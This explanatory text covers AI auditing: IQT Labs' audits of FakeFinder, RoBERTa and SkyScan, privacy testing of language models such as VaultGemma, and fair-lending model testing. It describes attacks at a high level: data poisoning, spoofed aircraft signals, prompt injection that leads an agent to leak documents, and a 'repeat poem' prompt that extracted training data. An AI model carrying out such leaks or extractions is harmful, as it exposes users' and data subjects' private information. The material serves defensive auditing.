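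The ethics part went less well. Brennen told Fischer, in *Interrogating RoBERTa*, that it was "like trying to evaluate the ethical implications of a hammer". The team searched a public database of AI incidents for past failures of language models and used them to fill in another ethical matrix, but still had no real users or purpose to assess. Brennen said the team would probably audit complete tools in future. A developer choosing among ready-made models can't wait for a complete tool, so a test for one likely use, such as the one with the novels, is still worthwhile.

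### The software and hardware around a model

The most serious security flaws the team described in FakeFinder and the systems around RoBERTa were in ordinary software. Ashley listed every software library FakeFinder used and checked whether known flaws in those versions affected it. He then found the worst problem by reading the code, according to *AI Assurance*, IQT Labs' account of this security work. FakeFinder did not properly check uploaded files, so an outsider without an account could have taken over the system, read other users' videos and tampered with the detectors. A debugging feature left switched on also let the auditors reach the models and their parameters. They recommended repairing the upload code, warning affected users, switching off debugging and automating the installation to prevent mistakes.

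RoBERTa has no interface of its own, so Ashley examined Jupyter Notebook, a program that millions of people use to write and run code, including code that calls AI models. Jupyter left certain private files out of its listings but still gave them to any logged-in user who requested them by name. An intruder could use this to steal passwords and reach the model. Ashley told Jupyter's developers privately and helped write the fix, which came out seven weeks after the discovery. IQT Labs' *Interrogating RoBERTa* says that Ashley found the flaw by accident, while making a mistake in reproducing an older attack. Another competent auditor could easily have missed it.

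These cases explain why the team wants audits to cover a model's software supply chain, meaning the libraries, hosting and tools that a developer takes from others. An auditor who tested only the model's answers would have found neither flaw. Attackers tend to choose the easiest way in, and few people have the expertise to trick a neural network. The framework includes a question about every level of the software.

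Attacks are only part of the risk. The team and BNH.AI collected 169 AI failures from news reports between 1988 and 2021 and found that 95% were unintentional. The true share of attacks may be higher, since victims can hide them or fail to notice them.

SkyScan's supply chain extended to physical equipment. The system picks up the radio signals that aircraft use to broadcast their position, points a camera at the aircraft and uses the signal to label the photograph. Developers can train image-recognition models on the labelled pictures. The auditors examined the hardware, the software, the ethics of automatic labelling and the biases that could arise from where and how the system collects its pictures. IQT Labs reports that the auditors designed and carried out ten attacks, including data poisoning and faked GPS and aircraft signals.

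The faked aircraft signals matter because SkyScan relies on the broadcast to label its photographs. An attacker who never touches the computer could make it label one aircraft as another, and a model trained on the pictures may learn the mistake. The team found that hardware made the audit much more complicated and created more ways to attack the system. It grouped the hardware risks as technical, mechanical or architectural to help decide how to reduce them. Two members could build attacks that combined hardware and software only because one of them knew hardware well, which supports the team's advice not to leave audits to data scientists alone.

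### What came too late

The FakeFinder audit came early enough to warn users, since the tool was still a prototype, but too late to influence its training data. Detecting other kinds of fake would require retraining or replacing the detectors. If the developers had examined Facebook's data before adopting the contest's winning models, they could have looked for better ones or described the tool accurately from the start. Facebook had hired actors for the videos and could have asked them their race and sex during filming, so that the auditors would not have had to guess.

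RoBERTa's developers had likewise set its mix of languages years earlier. According to Chadda and colleagues, people were downloading the four versions that the team audited about 27 million times a month by the summer of 2023, so a better version would not have reached every product already using the old one. The software flaws were easier to fix. Jupyter's repair took weeks, and Ashley worked with FakeFinder's developers on a repair for their tool. The team did not compare costs, but its experience supports auditing data before training a model on them.

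Each audit also took several months and examined a single system. Chadda and colleagues therefore automated the name-swapping test so that any developer could run it on a new model, but kept the names secret so that nobody could train a model to pass. IQT Labs had argued in an earlier post, *Is your AI a Clever Hans*, that sharing tests this way could reduce the cost of later evaluations to almost nothing. That can apply only to the automated part, because somebody still has to interview the developers and redraw the ethical matrix for each new use.

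### Auditing a model that acts

FakeFinder and RoBERTa produce results for a person or another program to use. A current model working as an agent can run commands, change files and send messages itself, so auditors have to examine what it can do as well as what it answers. For example, an automated scan examined ClawHub's *ADS-B Overhead*, an add-on that lets an agent track nearby aircraft from the same kind of broadcasts that SkyScan uses. The scan found that the add-on's documentation described running commands, opening network connections and writing files but declared no permissions. It also reported contact with outside services that the documentation did not mention. An auditor would have to confirm such findings by hand.

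The consequences of manipulated text are also worse with an agent. An unusual text fragment made RoBERTa miss a name, but prompt injection could make an agent send a private document to a stranger. Auditors would need to try such attacks and run the same task many times, because an agent may take different steps each time. They would also need a log of every step, since an agent can take a harmful action and still give a correct final answer. The framework's question about when a human must take part would need a separate answer for each kind of action. For example, an agent might be free to read a public web page but need approval to delete a file.

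## Testing a language model for leaks of its training data

A language model can leak personal data even when the software around it is secure, and privacy was not one of the four areas in which IQT Labs examined its tools. The model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in its training text, and it can memorise individual passages as it does so. CNIL's *Appel à manifestation d'intérêt (AMI)* (2026), a call for testers from the French data protection authority, compares this to a model that learns the exact face of "individual no. 4589" as well as what faces look like in general.

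In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model it had trained from the start with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change what a trained model reveals. Google stated the limit precisely and found no memorisation when it tested the model. Other researchers then tested it on different passages and found a lot of memorisation.

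### How training limits each passage's influence

VaultGemma's training data contained 13 trillion tokens of mostly English text, including web pages, code and scientific articles. Google had filtered out some personal information, but a filter can miss things. Software then cut the text into sequences of 1,024 tokens, each very roughly 750 words long.

Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in the technical report *VaultGemma*, used a method called differentially private stochastic gradient descent. Each training step works like this:

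1. The software picks a random batch of sequences, about 518,000 on average.
2. For each sequence, it calculates a gradient, which is the set of small parameter changes that would help the model predict that sequence.
3. It "clips" each gradient, scaling it down if its overall size is above a fixed limit.
4. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise to the total.
5. It divides the result by the batch size and uses it to adjust the parameters.

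If gᵢ is the gradient of sequence i, C the clipping limit, B the batch size and σ the noise multiplier, then:

average gradient = (1/B) × [Σ gᵢ × min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + σC × random noise]

Without clipping, an unusual sequence, such as the only text in the data about one person's debts, could change the parameters a lot. Clipping limits that change, and the noise helps to hide what remains. VaultGemma's noise multiplier was about 0.61, so the noise on each parameter was typically more than half the largest possible contribution from one sequence. A pattern that occurs in thousands of sequences still stands out from the noise because its contributions add up.

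The software repeated these steps 100,000 times, and an accounting program calculated how much the whole run could reveal. Larger batches reduce the effect of the noise but need more computing power. Google used 2,048 chips and shortened the sequences so that it could use larger batches. Sinha and McKenna (2025), in a blog post also titled *VaultGemma*, advise developers to train a much smaller model, with much larger batches, than they would without differential privacy.

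Developers can use less computation by taking an ordinary model and applying differential privacy only during fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a model to a task. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues warn that this can create a false sense of security, because it does nothing about passages the model has already memorised. If a bank fine-tunes an ordinary model this way on its old correspondence to draft letters, the method gives some protection to that correspondence but none to people whose details were in the original training data.

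### What the guarantee covers

A training procedure M is differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible trained models:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Including one record in the training data can raise the probability of any outcome to at most e^ε (epsilon) times what it would be without that record, plus a small allowance δ. A lower ε means stronger privacy. The limit also applies to anything an attacker does with the finished model, because the attacker's conclusions can depend on the record only through the model.

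Google guaranteed ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for VaultGemma. Since e² is about 7.4, an attacker who starts out 50% sure that a certain sequence was in the training data could become at most 88% sure, and one who starts at 1% could reach about 7%. Sinha and McKenna say informally that if a fact occurs in only one sequence, the model "essentially does not know that fact", which is a stronger claim than the formula alone supports.

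The guarantee also depends on what counts as a record. For VaultGemma, a record is one sequence, which may contain several short documents or part of a long one. If the same text occurs in two sequences, they count as separate records. Google's sampling could include a document up to seven times, though fewer than three times for most sources.

Repetition quickly weakens the limit. With k copies, the factor e^ε becomes e^(kε). Two copies raise it from 7.4 to about 55, three to about 400, and seven to about 1.2 million, which is no protection in practice. These are worst-case limits, so the actual leak may be much smaller, but the guarantee no longer rules out a large one.

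The same problem arises with repeated documents and with people whose data appear in many documents. A bank customer who wrote twenty letters might appear in twenty sequences, each with its own guarantee, but the customer would have very little protection overall. Sinha and McKenna say it is better to protect all of a user's data as a single unit when the developer can tell which data belong to whom. A bank could do that with its letters, but it is much harder with text from the open web, where nobody has a list of all the pages that mention a given person.

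### Prompting the model with training passages

The most direct test for memorisation is to give the model the beginning of a training passage and see whether it produces the rest. Google's version had four steps:

1. Take about a million samples of the training data, spread across its different sources.
2. Give the model the first 50 tokens of each sample.
3. Compare the model's next 50 tokens with the original.
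4. Count an exact match as "exactly memorised", and a match with up to 10% of the text changed as "approximately memorised".

Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues detected no memorisation of either kind in VaultGemma. The earlier Gemma models in the comparison were all trained without differential privacy, and all had memorised a detectable amount, although the newer ones had memorised less.

Finding no memorised passages in a sample of one million does not rule out a true rate as high as about three in a million. At that rate, the model would have memorised nearly 400,000 of the roughly 130 billion 100-token passages in its training data, even if the sample were perfectly representative. The test also included few of the passages most at risk, because most text in a large dataset occurs only once and models rarely memorise such text.

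In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* (2026), Diwan, Wang and Alabi looked for the riskier passages. They started with 15,000 passages from the Pile, a public collection of text, and could use 14,460 of them. Each passage occurred at least five times in the Pile, had only one continuation there, and was not just a repeated phrase. They split each passage into two halves of 50 tokens, much as Google had done.

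| Model | Completed exactly | Completed with under 10% changed |
|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | 7.6% | 12.7% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 10.7% | 18.2% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 10.9% | 17.1% |
| Gemma, 7 billion | 13.6% | 21.2% |

When Diwan and colleagues gave VaultGemma five attempts at each passage, the share it completed exactly rose to 9.8%. In one case, it was given half of a SHA-1 hash, a random-looking string of characters, and correctly produced the other half. It could hardly have guessed those characters, though a model can sometimes complete a predictable sentence it has never seen.

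This does not contradict Google's guarantee, which is weak for repeated text, but "no detectable memorisation" was true only of the kind of sample Google used. VaultGemma completed about 30% fewer passages than the two models closest to it, so the training probably helped. The comparison is rough, however, because the Llama model had different training data and the Gemma 2 model is twice VaultGemma's size. Larger models tend to memorise more. Diwan and colleagues also could not check how often each passage occurred in Google's data, because Google has not released it.

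They also tried 200 prompts such as "Email address of Alice is" and confirmed that two of the answers contained details of real people. This is weaker evidence because the researchers matched the answers to public web pages rather than to the training data, and a model might guess a work email address from an organisation's usual format.

An auditor with access to the training data can do better than either team by counting how often each passage occurs and reporting the results separately for passages that appear once, twice and so on. The developer could then remove the duplicates before the next training run.

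### Planting canaries

In the completion test, it can be hard to tell whether the model memorised a passage or guessed it. Auditors can avoid this by planting unique strings in the data before training. They call these strings canaries, after the birds that warned miners of gas. For the bank's letter-drafting model, the test might go as follows:

1. Invent several hundred sentences such as "The reference for Mr Orlan Veck is 482913", each with random digits.
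2. Toss a coin for each sentence to decide whether to add it to the training data, and keep a secret list of the results.
3. Train the model as usual.
4. Measure how probable the model considers each planted sentence, and compare it with the same sentence containing other digits.
5. Compare the results for planted sentences with those for the sentences left out.

There are a million possible six-digit references. If the model has learned nothing about Mr Veck, the planted number should rank somewhere at random among them. If it ranks first, the model has almost certainly memorised it. Researchers often express this as "exposure":

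exposure = log₂(number of possible strings) − log₂(rank of the planted string)

Here, a canary ranked first has an exposure of about 20, and one ranked halfway down has an exposure of 1. Measuring exposure is more sensitive than waiting for the model to write out the number, because a canary ranked 50th has leaked a good deal even if the model never produces it in ordinary use.

Auditors can also plant some canaries once and others five or ten times to measure the effect of repetition. The main disadvantage is that canaries must be planted before training begins, so an outside auditor who first sees the finished model cannot use them. Random digits may also be easier or harder to memorise than ordinary letters, so canaries can supplement the completion test but not replace it. Neither of Google's two accounts of VaultGemma describes a canary test.

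### Membership inference

In membership inference, an attacker who already has a record tries to tell whether it was in the training data. That fact alone can be sensitive. If a bank trained a model only on letters to customers in arrears, learning that someone's letter was included would reveal that the person was behind on payments.

The attack works because models tend to be more confident about text they have seen. Confidence alone is a poor guide, however, since a model will also find a standard letter easy to predict if it has seen thousands like it. Stronger attacks therefore estimate how confident the model would have been without the record:

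1. Train several similar models, known as reference or shadow models, some with the record and some without.
2. Measure how well each one predicts the record.
3. Measure how well the target model predicts it.
4. Calculate whether the target's result looks more like those of the models that had the record or those that did not.
5. Answer "member" if the evidence passes a threshold.

To score the attack, the auditor tries it on records known to be in or out of the training data. Suppose the bank used 10,000 letters for training and held back another 10,000. The auditor sets the threshold so that the attack wrongly flags only 10 of the held-back letters, a false-positive rate of 0.1%. If it flags 500 of the training letters, its true-positive rate is 5%. Even at this low rate, 500 of the 510 flagged letters were in the training data, so the attacker can be almost sure that any flagged customer's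 letter was used for training.

An average can hide the fact that an attack identifies some members with certainty. A common average measure, AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen member gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is no better than chance. An attack that identifies 20% of members with certainty and knows nothing about the rest has an AUC of 0.6. Another attack could have the same AUC by doing slightly better than chance on everyone, without exposing anyone in particular. Auditors should therefore report the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate.

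Training the reference models for a large language model takes so much compute that for years researchers either used weaker attacks without reference models or tried strong attacks on small models. Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, report that the weaker attacks were brittle, with close to arbitrary success, and that results from small models do not carry over to today's large ones. A developer could easily have seen a weak attack fail and wrongly concluded that the model did not leak its training data.

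Hayes and colleagues instead used LiRA, one of the strongest attacks, on language models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. They trained the reference models on over 20 billion tokens of web text. The attack worked better than chance, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. They also found that the relationship between membership inference success and other privacy measures is less simple than earlier work had suggested, so an auditor should not replace the completion test with this one.

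This is fairly reassuring for the average record, but an attacker could still be sure about a few records even with an AUC below 0.7. The models were also far smaller than today's leading ones. People outside the developer usually can't train suitable reference models for those larger models, because that requires similar data and enormous computing power.

A badly chosen set of non-members can also make an attack look much better than it is. If the bank's training letters all date from before 2024 and the held-back letters from after, an attack can score well by using new product names or interest rates to tell old letters from new ones, without detecting whether the model trained on them. Choosing the held-back letters at random prevents this.

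### Checking a claim of differential privacy

Membership inference can also test whether a developer's stated ε is true. Let S in the definition be the set of trained models that would make the attacker answer "member". If the record was in the data, the probability of that answer is the true-positive rate. If it was not, the probability is the false-positive rate. The definition therefore becomes:

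true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

If a model has a claimed ε of 2 and a negligible δ, an attack with a false-positive rate of 0.1% should find no more than e² × 0.1%, or about 0.74%, of the members. If an attack reliably finds 5% at that false-positive rate, the claim is false. The true-positive rate is then 50 times the false-positive rate, and since the natural logarithm of 50 is 3.9, the real ε must be at least about 3.9.

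A reliable test needs large samples, because small ones leave the false-positive rate very uncertain. With 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, a 0.1% false-positive rate means one misclassified letter, and the true rate could easily be five times as high. Suppose the test produces 50 true positives and one false positive. Using the lower end of a 95% confidence interval for the true-positive rate and the upper end for the false-positive rate, this result would show only that ε is at least about 1.9, which is not enough to refute a claimed ε of 2. With 10,000 of each and the same percentages, the lower bound would be about 3.2, which would refute the claim.

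These calculations treat each letter as an independent trial, but the definition concerns what would happen if the developer trained the model many times, with and without one record. Doing that with a large language model is too expensive, so auditors plant many canaries in one training run and adjust the statistics to account for their sharing one model.

A mathematical privacy guarantee still needs testing because the proof applies to an algorithm, and the program the developer runs may contain mistakes. For example, a programmer might clip the combined gradient of the whole batch, when the proof requires clipping each sequence's gradient separately. The model would train normally, so the developer might not notice that the stated ε was wrong. An auditor with white-box access should read the code as well as attack the model.

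A failed attack, however, does not confirm the claim. A successful attack shows that ε is at least a certain size, but establishing an upper limit requires a proof and a correct program. If the best attack shows that ε is at least 0.5, the real value could still be 2 or 20, because a better attacker might learn much more from the same model. *C'est quoi PANAME, ce nouvel outil français qui attaque les IA* (Lausson, 2026) reports that asking ChatGPT to repeat the word "poem" was once enough to make it reproduce training data. A tester who had tried only sensible prompts would probably have missed this.

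Outsiders can download VaultGemma's parameters, but without the training data they can't run most of these checks. They have to trust that Google implemented its method correctly.

### The cost in quality

Differential privacy made VaultGemma noticeably worse as a language model. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues compared it with Gemma 3, a similar-sized model trained without differential privacy, and with GPT-2, which dates from 2019:

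| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (simple science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google says private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from five years earlier. Some of the gap with Gemma 3 may have other causes, since VaultGemma used an older design and training recipe. But private training would be expected to cause the especially large drop in general knowledge, because clipping and noise make it hard to learn any fact that occurs only a few times.

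Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* that when a model trained with differential privacy has failed to learn a fact, it tends to make something up rather than leave it out. They asked models to write encyclopedia articles and checked each claim against Wikipedia. Articles by VaultGemma, a private model, were less accurate than those by the ordinary Gemma models, including a larger one trained on the same mixture of data.

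They also fine-tuned another model, GPT-J, on Wikipedia articles that included recent AI products. Without differential privacy, 37.7% of its claims about those products were correct, compared with 33.8% at an ε of 16 and 31.6% at the stricter ε of 8. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 32.9%, so at an ε of 8 it had apparently learned nothing useful about the products from the articles. The drop at an ε of 16 was not statistically significant for these articles, but five graduate students who checked a sample by hand also found more unsupported claims in the private model's writing.

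Ramesh and colleagues warn that perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, may not show how much privacy protection reduces a model's quality. The private models often did better on perplexity while getting more facts wrong. A bank that chose a private model for drafting letters would therefore need to check the names and amounts in its drafts, since the model may invent a customer's debts.

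### When a developer may call a model anonymous

In Europe, these tests have legal consequences. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, applies to personal data but not to anonymous information, so it does not apply to a model trained on personal data if the model itself is anonymous. If the model is not anonymous, anyone who uses it may need a legal basis for doing so, and must respect people's rights to be informed and to object.

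The Irish data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities, when a model counts as anonymous. The answer came in EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). A developer cannot assume that a model is anonymous just because its parameters are numbers and not text. Two things must both be "insignificant" for every person in the training data:

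- the likelihood that someone could extract personal data about them directly from the model
- the likelihood that someone could obtain such data by querying it, whether deliberately or by accident

The developer has to consider all the means that it or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, including people who get hold of the model without permission. National authorities decide case by case, and may expect more testing of a model that anyone can download than of one that only a company's employees can use.

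Google and the EDPB describe memorisation differently. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues at Google say in a footnote that a model's ability to reproduce training text does not mean that it contains a copy of that text. The EDPB says that information "absorbed" in the parameters can still be personal data if someone can extract it, regardless of how it is stored.

A developer who claims anonymity should be able to give the authority evidence about:

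- how it chose its data sources and removed unnecessary personal data
- what it did in training to protect privacy, such as using differential privacy
- any internal or external audits of those measures
- who tested the model, when and how, and what they found
- the risks that remain

The EDPB lists attacks that the tests could include, such as membership inference and making the model repeat its training data. It states that passing a test is evidence only of resistance to that attack. If the authority can't confirm from the documents that the developer took effective measures, it may find that the developer has broken its duty to demonstrate compliance.

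The opinion gives no maximum ε or memorisation rate, so a developer cannot establish anonymity just by citing a number. Google's guarantee for VaultGemma also covers each sequence, while the EDPB's criterion covers each person. Someone whose details occur in fifty sequences may therefore have almost no protection, even though someone who appears in only one is strongly protected. Anyone who wanted to call VaultGemma anonymous would have to account for the people who appear in many sequences separately, and the completions that Diwan and colleagues obtained would make that harder.

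The EDPB says that if a developer obtained its data unlawfully but then truly makes the model anonymous, the earlier violation should not affect the lawfulness of using the model. Such developers therefore have a strong reason to claim that their models are anonymous, which gives authorities a strong reason to check those claims.

### PANAME, a shared set of attacks

*Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026), from the French regulator CNIL, lists warning signs that a model may have memorised personal data. These include names or exact dates in the training data, duplicated or unusual records, many parameters for the amount of data, and training without a safeguard such as differential privacy. In most cases, CNIL expects the developer to attack the model and document the results. For example, it says that a language model trained on unaltered text from the internet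 would need such tests.

CNIL recommends starting with easy attacks and moving on to harder ones. A few well-chosen prompts may be enough to show that a model has memorised some of its training data. The developer can then stop testing and assume that all types of data in the training set can be extracted. If the prompts don't reveal any memorised data, the developer has to keep testing.

Many companies would struggle to run these tests. According to CNIL's *PANAME* (2025), research on the attacks is scattered, the available code often needs a lot of work before a company can use it, and there is no standard way to test. In June 2025, CNIL and three partners therefore began an 18-month project to build a shared software library, PANAME (Privacy Auditing of AI Models). PEReN, a government unit for digital regulation, leads the programming. ANSSI, the cybersecurity agency, contributes its knowledge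 of attacks, and a research project led by the computer science institute Inria provides scientific direction.

The partners published the first version of PANAME on 7 December 2026, after trials with about thirty volunteer companies. Data Governance Signal's *CNIL, Inria, PEReN and ANSSI release PANAME, an open-source library* describes five steps: connecting to the model, preparing the data, running the attacks, calculating the risk and producing a report. The attacks include membership inference, reconstructing training data and inferring a missing detail about a person. Some need only black-box access, while others need white-box access. PANAME tests the model itself, whereas Britain's regulator has audited how makers of hiring software handle personal data.

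A common library should make results easier to compare, since two developers who run the same attack with the same settings won't get different results just because one wrote weaker code. But the user still chooses the data, and a developer who samples a million passages at random could repeat Google's result without learning much about duplicated text. The stronger attacks also need reference models. CNIL asked prospective testers whether they could supply such models and, if not, whether computing power was the main obstacle.

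The tests themselves carry a privacy risk, because a successful attack produces personal data. CNIL told the volunteers to work in a secure environment, limit who could see the results, record what they did, and avoid using the extracted data to make decisions about individuals. The partners also warn that a model may still leak data even if PANAME detects no leaks.

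## How US banks test lending models for discrimination

US lenders have tested their models for discrimination for decades. Banks and regulators keep the results confidential, and outsiders knew little about this testing until Black, Bogen and colleagues published the first empirical account, *The Fair Lending Model* (2026). They interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, outside vendors and regulators from dozens of organisations. Everyone they interviewed at a regulated lender described a dedicated fair-lending team, and almost all believed they had to test their models. The teams varied widely in what they measured and how hard they looked for a fairer model.

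The lender's own staff do most of this testing, which makes it first-party auditing. They expect government examiners to check their work, unlike the teams that Google's procedure was written for.

### What the law forbids

Two federal laws forbid discrimination in lending. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 covers mortgages and other housing credit, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 covers all types of credit. ECOA at first prohibited discrimination based only on sex and marital status, and Congress added race, religion, national origin, age and other characteristics in 1976.

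Lawyers distinguish two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means basing a decision on a protected characteristic, for example by charging women a higher interest rate. Disparate impact occurs when a seemingly neutral practice disadvantages a protected group. For example, a bank that lends only to people who have lived at the same address for five years applies the same rule to everyone but will refuse more members of any group that moves often.

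A disparate impact is not automatically unlawful. Regulation B, which implements ECOA, recognised disparate impact from 1977. Its official commentary, adopted in 1985, let a lender defend a practice that had a disparate impact by showing that it met a legitimate business need. The defence failed if the lender could reasonably have met that need equally well with less disparate impact. Lenders therefore look for alternative models as well as measuring gaps. In 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the regulation, removed disparate impact from it. Black and colleagues' participants described their work before that change.

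### Risk rating and the review of variables

Banks first give a new model a risk rating, which determines how much testing it gets. The rating depends mainly on how directly the model affects customers. Models that approve loans or set interest rates usually get the most testing, while a model that forecasts how many staff a call centre needs would get very little.

A model can also get a lower rating because its inputs are familiar. A lawyer at one bank told Black and colleagues that the bank often skipped statistical tests, even on credit models, if the inputs were ordinary credit data. The bank saw little value in testing because staff were not sure what they would change as a result. That is a weak reason to skip the tests, since ordinary credit data can produce large gaps between groups, and the bank can't know how large they are until it measures them.

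Next, reviewers check the model's input variables for protected characteristics and ask whether each other variable has an intuitive connection with creditworthiness. Then they calculate how closely each one correlates with a protected characteristic, in case it acts as a proxy. A former regulator said that lenders often keep colour-coded lists of variables. Models may not use red variables, yellow ones need more analysis, and green ones have a clear and defensible relationship to credit. A borrower's record of missed payments would probably be green, and a postcode might be yellow or red because many American neighbourhoods are racially segregated.

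This review mainly guards against disparate treatment. It is cheap, and a bank can do it before training anything. But it can miss variables that act as a proxy together even if none of them does so alone. For example, where a customer shops, what type of phone they use and how long they have rented their home might each correlate only slightly with race, but a machine-learning model could combine them and in effect infer it.

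### Estimating race from a surname and an address

To test for disparate impact, a bank needs to know which group each applicant belongs to. Mortgage applicants may state their race, but lenders generally lack that information for other loans. Many therefore estimate it with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines two sets of census figures:

probability of a race, given surname and area ∝ (share of people with that surname who are of that race) × (share of that race's population who live in that area)

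The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the last step is to scale the results so they add up to 100%. Suppose 50% of people with an applicant's surname are Black, 40% are White and 10% belong to other groups. The applicant's neighbourhood contains 3 in every 100,000 of the country's Black residents, but only 1 in every 100,000 of its White residents and 1 in every 100,000 of its other residents.

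| Group | Surname share × area share | Estimated probability |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.50 × 3 = 1.5 | 75% |
| White | 0.40 × 1 = 0.4 | 20% |
| Other | 0.10 × 1 = 0.1 | 5% |

The bank can then give this person a weight of three-quarters among Black applicants and one-fifth among White applicants when it calculates approval rates. Or it can assign people to a group only if their probability of belonging to it passes a threshold, and leave out the rest.

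Both approaches introduce errors. A Black applicant who lives in a mostly White suburb and has a common English surname will count mainly as White. If such applicants are richer than average, the bank may overstate the gap in approvals because it has counted some of its richer Black applicants as White. With the weighted method, errors can also mix the groups together and hide part of a real gap.

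Black and colleagues report that a 2014 CFPB paper on the method tacitly gave lenders a way to test without asking customers about race. They also think it gave lenders less reason to collect accurate data, because they could use an accepted estimate instead. Lenders have no comparable method for most other protected characteristics, such as disability. One engineer said firms mostly tested for race and sex and were not very interested in going further, since regulators seemed satisfied.

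### Measuring the gap in approvals

The usual starting point is the adverse impact ratio, here one group's approval rate divided by the comparison group's. If a model would approve 42% of Black applicants and 60% of White applicants:

adverse impact ratio = 42% ÷ 60% = 0.70

This is below 0.80, the four-fifths benchmark that IQT Labs also used.

A ratio above 0.80 does not protect a bank from legal liability. The benchmark comes from 1978 federal guidelines on hiring, which offered it as a rule of thumb for deciding which practices deserved a closer look. The guidelines also allow a smaller gap to count as adverse impact, and ECOA contains no such number. As with RoBERTa, a model can pass despite a large gap. Approval rates of 80% and 90% give a ratio of 0.89, although the first group is refused twice as often.

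Lenders also check whether a gap is statistically significant, meaning larger than chance would easily produce. A common way is to divide the gap by its standard error, the typical size of a gap that would arise by chance if both groups had the same underlying approval rate:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' approval rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the approval rate for both groups combined. Analysts usually call a gap significant if z is above about 2. The last row of the table uses the earlier loan model's approval rates for women and men and assumes equal numbers of each.

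| Approval rates | Applicants in each group | Adverse impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42% and 60% | 50 | 0.70 | 1.8 |
| 42% and 60% | 500 | 0.70 | 5.7 |
| 48% and 60% | 5,000 | 0.80 | 12.0 |

With 50 applicants in each group, the model fails the benchmark, but the gap could be due to chance. The loan model just meets the benchmark with 5,000 in each group, although the gap between men and women is very unlikely to be due to chance. At a very large lender, even tiny gaps will be statistically significant, so analysts also need to ask whether a gap is big enough to matter in practice. If the bank has estimated applicants' race, the true uncertainty is greater than this formula gives.

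Vendors described two other measures. In its simplest form, the marginal effect is the gap in percentage points, which is 18 in the first example. The standardised mean difference is useful for scores and prices. It divides the gap between two groups' averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary. If the groups average 640 and 670 and the standard deviation is 100, the standardised difference is 0.3.

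One lender used none of these as its main test. It compared the model's predicted default rate for each group with that group's past rate, and considered the risk of discrimination low if the model did not increase the difference between groups. This test can detect a model that exaggerates a group's risk, but it cannot show whether another model would predict defaults equally well and approve more applicants from that group.

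The methods vary partly because regulators never prescribed one. A lender's engineer said that any reasonable approach would do because there was "no black and white, right or wrong, answer here".

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

If the gap is too large by the lender's own measure, the team may look for a less discriminatory alternative, a model that performs about as well with a smaller gap. Black and colleagues found two very different ways of searching for one.

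Most participants described "drop-one" analysis. The team removes one variable, retrains the model, and records how its accuracy and the gap between groups change, then puts the variable back and removes another. A model with 30 variables yields only 30 alternatives. The method suits a small, simple model, but in a complex one the remaining variables often carry much the same information as the missing one, so removing it hardly changes the gap. One participant, who had worked as both a regulator and an engineer, said that the method "doesn't work anymore".

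A few lenders built thousands of candidate models by varying the inputs, how the software combined them and the training settings. They then chose the fairest candidate whose performance was within 1–2% of the best. Some used demographic data only at the end, to choose among finished models. One engineer's firm instead used adversarial networks, in which models train against each other, and found this far more effective than dropping variables.

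The choice of tolerance can matter as much as the search. Many lenders measure performance with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic. If 70% of people who default score below 600, compared with 20% of people who repay, and no other score separates them better, KS is 0.50. The figures below are invented:

| Version of the model | KS | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.500 | 0.70 |
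| Years at current address removed | 0.496 | 0.73 |
| New mix of variables and settings | 0.491 | 0.82 |
| Another new mix | 0.480 | 0.88 |

A lender that accepts no loss of performance keeps the original. With a 1% tolerance, KS must be at least 0.495, so the lender can only remove the address variable. A 2% tolerance lowers the minimum to 0.490 and allows the third version. If the approval rate for White applicants stayed at 60%, that version would approve about seven more of every 100 Black applicants than the original.

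When a team searches through thousands of candidate models, some will look fair on the test data by luck, so the team should test its choice again on fresh applications. A change that helps one group can hurt another. One engineer described checking a "2 by 7 matrix" of demographic groups. Researchers have produced few practical tools for improving results in all of these groups at once.

### Who decides whether to use it

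The fair-lending team normally can't insist on the fairer model. Participants said the team advises the business side of the bank, which weighs the cost of the change against the legal risk of keeping the original. An executive may reject the advice and accept that risk. In Google's procedure, auditors also report their findings but have no veto.

Much of the argument is about how much performance a bank should give up to reduce disparities. A vendor recalled modellers who rejected alternatives with a KS of 0.49 because the original had 0.50. The vendor said banks often let a model's performance slip by 2.5% or 5% as conditions change before they retrain it, and asked why they could not accept a similar loss to reduce a disparity. Banks could reasonably reply that they tolerate slippage rather than choose it, and that a small loss of accuracy can cost a large lender a lot of money. But a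 bank that makes this argument should be able to estimate the cost. Some lenders did forecast it in dollars, while others relied on abstract measures of accuracy.

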